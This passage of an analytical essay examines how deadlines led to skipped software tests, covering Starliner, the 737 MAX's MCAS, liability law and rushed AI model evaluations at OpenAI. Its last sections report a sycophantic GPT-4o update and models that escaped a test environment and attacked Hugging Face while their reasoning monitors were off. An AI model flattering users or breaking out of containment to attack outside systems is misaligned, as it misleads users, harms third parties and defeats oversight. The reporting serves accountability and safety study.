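After the clock failed, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second fault. When the capsule discarded its service module before re-entry, the module's thrusters might have fired wrongly and driven it into the capsule. The Space Review reported that Paul Hill, of NASA's safety panel, saw the potential for "a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Before the flight, engineers had tested this software with a simulation of the module's propulsion controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for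 engine tests. The simulation had the wrong information about the thrusters, so the test passed. During the mission the real controller was back in the laboratory, and the engineers ran the sequence again, found the fault and sent a repair to the capsule before it came home.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to an experiment, because the sequence passed with a stand-in and failed with the real part. It is an imperfect experiment, since the engineers were by then looking for exactly this kind of fault.

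A joint NASA and Boeing review team called for 61 actions to address the two software faults, including better end-to-end testing. NASA did not explain in its summary of the initial findings why Boeing split up the tests, so the only explanation comes from Boeing, which had an interest in denying that it had cut corners. Nobody was hurt, and the main consequence was a second test flight, which Boeing agreed to make at no cost to taxpayers, according to AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*.

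The programme was under pressure because it was years behind schedule and NASA still depended on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts. That pressure could plausibly have discouraged the team from running longer tests or waiting for the controller to come back from New Mexico, but this is an inference, and Mulholland's account contradicts it. SpaceQ (2026) reports that a NASA investigation of Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, blamed schedule pressure. The main faults on that flight were in the thrusters and helium system, and the finding is not evidence about software tests before 2019.

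### Documented and inferred pressure

The table sets the main omitted tests beside the evidence that cost or schedule pressure played a part.

| Omitted test | Reason given | Cost or schedule pressure | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5: real guidance units on the new trajectory | Trajectory not in specification; units already tested; simulation imprecise | None recorded | Yes, according to the inquiry |
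| Phoenix: pilot in one department | Too many defects, and no time to reschedule | Documented | Probably, but executives already knew of many faults |
| TSB: both data centres under load | Cash machines would have stopped for hours | Inferred | Probably |
| TSB: separate phase of repeated tests | No time | Documented | Unknown |
| Starliner: launch simulation continued to the engine burn | Testing in segments seemed more logical | Inferred; Boeing denies it | Yes, according to Boeing |
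| Starliner: real propulsion controller | In use elsewhere | Inferred | Yes; it did so during the flight |

The strongest evidence of pressure comes from broad tests that people dropped for lack of time, but it is hard to say which faults those tests would have found. Where investigators could match a missing test to a particular fault, people had usually given a practical or technical reason for leaving it out.

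One explanation is that deadlines mattered less in these cases than popular accounts suggest, which seems right for Ariane 5. Another is that people working to a fixed date more readily accept a technical argument for testing less, and inquiries record only the argument. TSB may be an example. The bank could have arranged a few hours without cash machines more easily if it had not already been struggling to find slots for its tests. But the regulators did not find that the date caused the bank to decide against the outage, and their notices don't contain enough evidence to settle the question.

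Popular lists of software failures usually include Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation of the Therac-25 in 1993, criticised the thin testing of its software but put more weight on overconfidence in the software, the removal of hardware safety locks, code reused from earlier machines and a poor response to reports of injuries. They did not trace the thin testing to a deadline, so the case is poor evidence about release pressure, though it is good evidence about weak testing.

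### Hindsight and selection

The four projects are well known because they failed, so we can't use them to judge how dangerous it is to leave out a test. Suppose 1,000 projects skip a certain test and 20 of them fail as a result. Investigators will study those 20 and find the missing test every time, but they won't study the other 980, which saved money and didn't fail.

The missing test looks easier in hindsight than it was. Mulholland said that after the flight it was "very easy to see what we should have done". Running one simulation for a few more minutes takes almost no effort, but before the flight his engineers did not know which one to extend. If there had been 200 plausible variations of the 25-hour mission, running them one after another would have taken almost seven months.

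This objection is weaker when an organisation had already planned the test. Ariane 5's engineers had planned to put the real guidance units in their simulations, the Canadian department had planned its pilot, and TSB had planned to test both data centres. All three thought the test was worth its cost before they knew of the fault. The objection is stronger for Starliner, because Mulholland does not mention any earlier plan for a full run.

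In all four cases, the missing test would have run the real system, or its real parts, in conditions close to actual use. This pattern is narrower than the claim that deadlines cause failures. In three of the cases, people instead inferred from successful tests or use that a guidance unit that worked on Ariane 4 would work on Ariane 5, that two data centres would cope if one did, and that a mission would succeed if each of its segments did. The fault in each case lay in an assumption behind the inference, so the tests they had already run could not reveal it. In the fourth case, Phoenix, executives had direct evidence that the system was not ready and launched it anyway.

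The people who went without these tests also seem not to have worked out the risks. The Canadian department did not assess the effect of cancelling its pilot, TSB did not list the one-centre test as a risk, and Ariane 5's reviewers did not realise that their tests left a gap. These omissions were made at the time, so they are not a product of hindsight. However, this section covers only failures, and successful projects may be just as careless.

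TSB could have properly assessed the test's value without predicting the fault. Suppose it had put the cost of four hours without cash machines at £1 million and the cost of a failed switchover at £100 million, less than a third of the later estimate. The test would then have been worth running if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing such a failure. It would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower, because no British bank had used the system before and TSB had not itself checked the configuration of the two new data centres.

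## How certification and liability change the incentive to test

A regulator can make a company test longer by forbidding release until the company produces certain evidence, and the law can do so by making the company pay for the harm its product does after release. In the running example of a program with 1,250 faults, a maker that bears a fifth of the cost of failures releases on day 80 with 250 faults left. The maker would have to test until day 161 if a regulator forbade release with more than 50 faults left, and would choose to do so if courts made it pay for all the harm. In practice, neither method is this exact, because regulators can't count the remaining faults and courts miss much of the harm.

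### How the FAA delegates its checks

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the US must show the FAA that the design meets the agency's safety regulations. The company runs the tests and analyses, and often one of its employees decides whether the evidence for a requirement is good enough. The FAA lets Boeing appoint some of its engineers as representatives, who make these decisions on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. An FAA office supervises the representatives and makes the decisions that the agency has kept for itself.

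Most aviation authorities delegate like this because it gives them access to specialists they don't employ. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities accepted in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. Checking everything directly would take a lot of staff. When Boeing later repaired the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the FAA delegated none of the decisions about the changes. The FAA (2020) says it spent more than 60,000 hours on the work, or about 30 person-years.

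This arrangement is weak because representatives can hold up their own employer's schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

### The 737 MAX and the simulator

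In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Airlines already had thousands of 737 pilots, and Boeing wanted them to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

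Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing was also cutting costs. In 2012 it removed 2,000 hours, about one person's work for a year, from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics haven't broken anything. Nothing ties this cut directly to the crashes. The most important omissions concerned one piece of software.

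The new engines could push the aircraft's nose up in certain manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing mentioned it to the FAA in two lines of a 482-slide presentation in 2012, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The next year, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. If they presented it as new, according to the minutes, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the plan.

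In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. The stabiliser on the tail has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so MCAS could now move it by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing also dropped the condition that the aircraft be turning or pulling up hard, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now set MCAS off. The aircraft had two of these sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the false reading continued, MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot countered its last movement.

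Hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising an MCAS malfunction and correcting it quickly. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents recorded this between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA, and the committee's staff found no evidence that it did.

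Other warnings came from inside the company. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS might end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the redesign, and it did not simulate the combination of failures and alarms that a broken sensor would produce.

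That test would have been inexpensive. Boeing could have put a few airline pilots in a simulator, fed MCAS a false reading without warning them and timed their responses. But if they had responded slowly, Boeing would have had to redesign MCAS or accept simulator training and pay Southwest. This incentive could matter even if nobody reasoned this way deliberately. When a rule requires more work on new or hazardous features, companies also have an incentive to conclude that a feature is neither new nor hazardous.

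### Two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a second-hand sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the stabiliser problem. On 29 October the next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

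An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the Boeing 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing tested the software in 2015 without noticing the mistake. It discovered the mistake in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020 and did not tell the airlines.

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure, and Boeing began to change the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That averages one every two years over 30 years, which may have made a few more months of flying seem safe. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two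 crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Both crashes had more than one cause. Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing's design, the sensor repair, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian final report, published in 2022, attributed the false reading in the second crash to an electrical fault. American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and wanted the crew's role examined more closely. Sensors break and crews get confused on other aircraft too, but on these flights MCAS turned one bad reading into repeated dives.

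### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing maintained that it had followed the rules, and its assumption about pilots did come from FAA guidance. Even after the first crash, it told the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect pilots' "knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and accepted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

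The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA knew little about the final form of MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

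The House report, written by Democratic staff without Republican colleagues, is the harshest of these accounts. It calls two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the aircraft complied. Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and its documents were so fragmented that the reviewers struggled to tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance.

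### What changed after 2020

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also have to train in a simulator, which Boeing had recommended in January 2020.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA approves each representative individually and can fine managers who interfere with their work. It must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a new critical feature. These measures address the problems with MCAS fairly directly.

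Other reforms have been slower. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website lists two as still open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, which requires a manufacturer modifying an old design to meet newer regulations only for the changed and affected parts. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those reaction times had previously been assumed without testing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The failure did not involve software, but it suggested that the new law had not ended the pressure on Boeing's factories.

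### Is certification worth its cost?

The best evidence for certification is how rarely airliners crash. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Worldwide, there was about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the years before the review of the MAX, while the MAX had two in roughly half a million flights.

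Certification doesn't account for all of the improvement in airline safety, because engines, pilot training and accident investigation improved over the same period. There are no uncertified airliners to compare against, and the closest substitute is home-built light aircraft, which don't have to meet the usual design standards. They made up about 10% of American private aircraft in 2011 and had 21% of the fatal accidents. Their owners also fly differently and often test the aircraft themselves, so this is only weak evidence that certification improves safety.

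Certification can also delay repairs. Boeing could have fixed the broken sensor alert in 2017 but planned to wait three years and include the fix in the launch of another model. One plausible reason is that every change to certified software needs new evidence and approval, so making several at once is cheaper. Delay matters more for a security flaw, which attackers may exploit within days. A sensible rule would let a company release an urgent repair first and complete the paperwork afterwards. Somebody would have to decide which repairs are urgent, though, and CrowdStrike's experience shows that hurried updates also carry risks.

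Another objection is that companies meet the documentation requirements and neglect the danger. This happened with MCAS, and Ross Anderson had made a similar complaint about security evaluations done by laboratories that the vendors chose and paid. In 2016, the FAA needed to know about one simulator session and one redesign of MCAS, and more documents would not have helped it much.

Rules also protect established companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and a newcomer has fewer customers to spread it over. The Changed Product Rule adds to Boeing's advantage. The FAA excused the MAX from having a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, partly because adding one to the old design would have been expensive. A newcomer with no old design to modify could not have made that argument. The exemption may also have made the alarms harder to understand on both flights that crashed.

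### Why software licences exclude liability

An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator that its aircraft are safe, and has to answer in court if one crashes. Most software makers have not had to do either, and their licences typically offer the program "as is" and limit any compensation to the price paid.

Software makers have some good reasons for not offering a real warranty. A customer may use a $50 spreadsheet to price a $50 million contract, and the maker can't know about that or charge for the risk. The maker also knows that faults remain, and a single fault could affect every customer on the same day, which makes the risk hard to insure. And since buyers can't easily judge reliability, a company that offered a real warranty would have to raise its price for a benefit few would notice.

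American courts have mostly upheld licence terms that limit a software maker's liability. In one case, Mortenson, a building contractor, submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a fault in its bidding software. Timberline, the software's maker, already knew about the fault and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's compensation to the price of the program. Mortenson might have done no better without a contract, because American courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses caused by ordinary negligence.

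Limits on liability are not absolute. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such a cap may not apply to. But gross negligence is hard to prove, and few customers have Delta's legal budget.

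### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which revises the Product Liability Directive of 1985, software will soon count as a product whether or not it comes inside a device. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists online services and AI systems among the software the directive covers. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless, and no licence can take that right away.

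The Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Products put on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

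Several provisions directly affect testing. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but the case is too technical for the claimant to prove in full. A maker also stays liable for faults caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

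The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a company can't use the defence just because it didn't look. It is less clear how courts will treat very rare faults. In the running example, testers would need 20,000 days on average to find the worst fault. They could find it with known methods, but no company would test for that long. The defence would probably fail because it doesn't take cost into account.

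Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes are excluded. A patient given an overdose by a radiotherapy machine could claim, and so could someone whose family photographs a program deleted. The businesses that CrowdStrike's update shut down could not claim, and neither could bank customers who lost only money because they couldn't reach their accounts. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

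Nobody yet knows whether the Directive will lead companies to test more. The European Commission has to report by December 2030 on how it has worked.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, works before release as well as after it. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, though not aircraft, cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Its duties arrive in stages:

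| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties on design, testing, documentation and updates |

The reporting duty gives a maker 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The duty also covers products already on sale. From December 2027, makers will have to assess the security risks of a new product, release it without known exploitable flaws, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

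Most makers will assess their own products, but some of the more sensitive kinds, such as firewalls, will need outside assessment. Self-assessment keeps costs down but relies on the company even more than the FAA's delegation does, because the person who signs the form doesn't represent the regulator. But the Act and the Directive reinforce each other, because a court will presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule that should have prevented the harm.

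The ban on known flaws could discourage companies from looking for them, much as Boeing had little reason to time more pilots. The Act counters this by requiring regular security tests. AI will make the ban harder to comply with, because it finds flaws much faster than people repair them. Many commercial products contain open-source components, so a maker may have to repair a flawed component itself, replace it or show that attackers can't exploit the flaw in its product.

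### How much testing liability would buy

In the release-date model, most of the waste disappears once the maker bears half the cost of failures, so even imperfect liability helps. A law that made the maker responsible for all the harm would achieve this even if only half of the victims claimed. Excessive liability does limited damage. A maker that had to pay double the cost of failures would test until day 196, for a total cost of 221 units, compared with a minimum of 211. These totals leave out what customers lose while they wait for the release, which would make excessive liability look worse.

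But people often don't bring small claims. Someone who loses an evening's work to a crash won't hire a lawyer, even if a million others have lost an evening's work too. Full compensation would also raise prices, and it can make customers careless about installing patches or keeping backups. The Directive lets courts reduce an award when the victim was partly at fault.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator could, because the company can then decide for itself what to test. Regulation works better when victims are unlikely to sue or the company couldn't pay. In a 2011 model of software security by Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, security standards can do better when attackers rarely strike before a patch exists. If such attacks are common and patching is not too expensive, it is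 best to make the vendor pay part of its customers' losses. AI may be moving software towards that second situation, since attackers can use it to find flaws that nobody has patched.

Boeing's handling of MCAS suggests that liability is not always enough to make a company test thoroughly. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, and it could expect to pay heavily for a crash. Common estimates put the cost of the grounding at about $20 billion. Even a 2% chance of such a loss would have justified paying Southwest almost $400 million and training pilots in simulators. Boeing's engineers presumably thought the chance was much lower, and they had not run the tests that might have corrected them. The decision-makers' incentives also differed from the company's. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule, three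 years before the company began to pay for the grounding.

### When the loss is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Suppose one of the 1,250 faults in the running example would cause a million units of damage and is as easy to find as the others. A company that could pay for all the damage would test until day 495. But a company worth only 10,000 units would stop on day 271, because 10,000 is the most it could lose.

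Stopping early saves the maker 224 units on testing. It also leaves a 0.44% chance that the fault is still in the program, an expected loss of about 4,400 units for other people. Testing until day 495 would have reduced the chance to about 0.005% and the expected loss to 50 units. Raising the damages a court can award would not change the maker's decision, because the maker is already risking everything it has. A large company can create the same situation on purpose by putting a risky product into a small subsidiary.

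Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive to test if the insurer inspects the testing and charges more for a worse product. But insurers need some record of losses to set a price, and they limit what they will cover. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. After the 2011 meltdowns, the government had to rescue the company and by 2016 estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times the required cover.

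The EU's Directive leaves nuclear accidents to international treaties where those apply. For other products, it lets member states compensate victims from a special fund if the maker is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Such a fund would help victims, but it would encourage testing only if companies with riskier products paid more into it, which would require measuring that risk before any failure.

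## How release pressure has affected the testing of AI models

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how long to test a model before releasing it. Evaluations, the AI counterpart of software tests, measure what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluation might check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it lies about work it has done.

Public evidence of rushed evaluations comes from company statements, internal messages that reporters have seen, and anonymous sources. Most of it concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff may talk to reporters more than staff at rival companies do, so this evidence doesn't show that OpenAI tests less than its rivals.

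### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into a single week.

Three people who spoke anonymously said members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had also invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

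A representative of the team that ran the evaluations confirmed that the work took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. His team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff, and promised more time in future.

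The one-week figure is about as well established as anything in this record, since the critics and the company's representative agree on it, though they disagree about whether a week was long enough. The representative also said that his team had agreed on a fallback plan with senior executives in April. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because testers could then report a problem without delaying the launch. But they still needed enough time to find the problem, and the team had warned the internal advisory group reviewing the results that the group would have little time too.

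Even the critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. A company that hurries its checks on a model everyone thinks is safe may find it easier to hurry them on the next one if nothing goes wrong. NASA came to accept damage to the Shuttle's boosters in a similar way.

Two former employees criticised the company's launch culture under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. He had left in February, before the GPT-4o evaluations, so he was presumably describing earlier work.

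### Days instead of months for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, including o3, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One person familiar with that work said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

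If finding such a capability takes two months on average, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day, they have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 8% chance in five days. To reach 95% in five days, they would have to do 36 times as much work each day.

That comparison is probably too harsh on OpenAI. Once somebody has found a dangerous capability in one model, testers can check the next model for it in hours. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Extra testers can also make up for lost time, as they did in the Finnish text-editor experiment. But automation works best for checks that somebody has already thought of. It is less useful for discovering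 what a more capable model can do that earlier ones couldn't, and testers presumably used some of their six months with GPT-4 for that.

The sources blamed competition. One person testing o3 said OpenAI wanted to release it faster because there was more demand for it, and called this "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI wanted to keep up with companies including Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

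OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models that its staff had trained further for a harmful task, such as making a virus more transmissible. Such testing is expensive because it requires special data and outside experts, but it gives a better idea of what a determined criminal could do with a model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that if the company was not keeping this commitment, people deserved to know. OpenAI answered that nobody had set a standard for such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

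OpenAI also ran some evaluations on a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development. A former employee, speaking anonymously, called it bad practice to release a different model from the one that testers had evaluated. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint can go on alongside development without causing delays. But under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, tests of the checkpoint would not count as tests of the final model.

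Other AI companies faced similar complaints. The following month, a CNBC article, reprinted by NBC Los Angeles as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them anonymous. They said that staff at the leading companies faced ever tighter timelines, at the expense of research and safety checks. The article also quotes a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". The memo is written evidence of pressure for speed, but the quoted words don't mention testing.

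### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. This account comes from OpenAI's own statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

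The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

An OpenAI model update had passed its evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI put the good results ahead of its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

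OpenAI's trial of the new version on a few users was a kind of staged release, but it failed to catch the model's flattery. Such trials rely on users complaining or their machines crashing when something is wrong. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault looked like an improvement. Another month of the same trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistaken view that the new version was better.

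OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account, so the case is weak evidence about release pressure. It is better evidence of which problems could stop a launch. At the time, OpenAI could hold back a model if safety evaluations showed it was likely to help a malicious user. It used tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and they did not block releases. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat such problems as a reason to withhold a model, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also added an evaluation for flattery.

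### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, the models escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

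In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security investigation. The people leading it did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen in May. They made repairs and restarted the evaluations, but by 8 July the models had regained internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of these signs.

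OpenAI also had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work. It used them during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

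On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident. The story also ran in DT Next and in the Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In messages seen by the reporters, the employees had written that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, but it is unclear whether this account comes from the messages or the employees' recollection. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI then added no new security measures.

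OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it was improving its security but recognised "a need to move faster". The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

Of the evidence about OpenAI, this comes closest to linking release pressure with a particular failure. Employees warned about missing monitoring, executives cited the release date, and some months later inadequately monitored models broke into another company. But it is difficult to conclude that the deadline caused the break-in, for two reasons.

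OpenAI gives a different explanation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company says it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on models its own staff were using because it thought those were the riskiest activities. If so, it misjudged the risks, and could have done so even without a deadline. Both explanations may be true. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever OpenAI monitors. That could have discouraged wider monitoring, though no source says it did.

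The model mainly responsible was also a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A launch date for other models may still have put everyone under time pressure, because the company uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards its products need. This is an inference that the published messages don't establish.

Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had attacked outside companies during tests. It and a testing partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Google and Meta have also reported that models escaped from tests. OpenAI and these three competitors may all have hurried, or they may all have underestimated what their models could do, and the incidents fit either explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former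 OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, thought the problem was partly specific to OpenAI because of its very poor security and sloppy training, but he added that its rivals were not much better.

### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI's response to the incident is evidence that a company competing with others can slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

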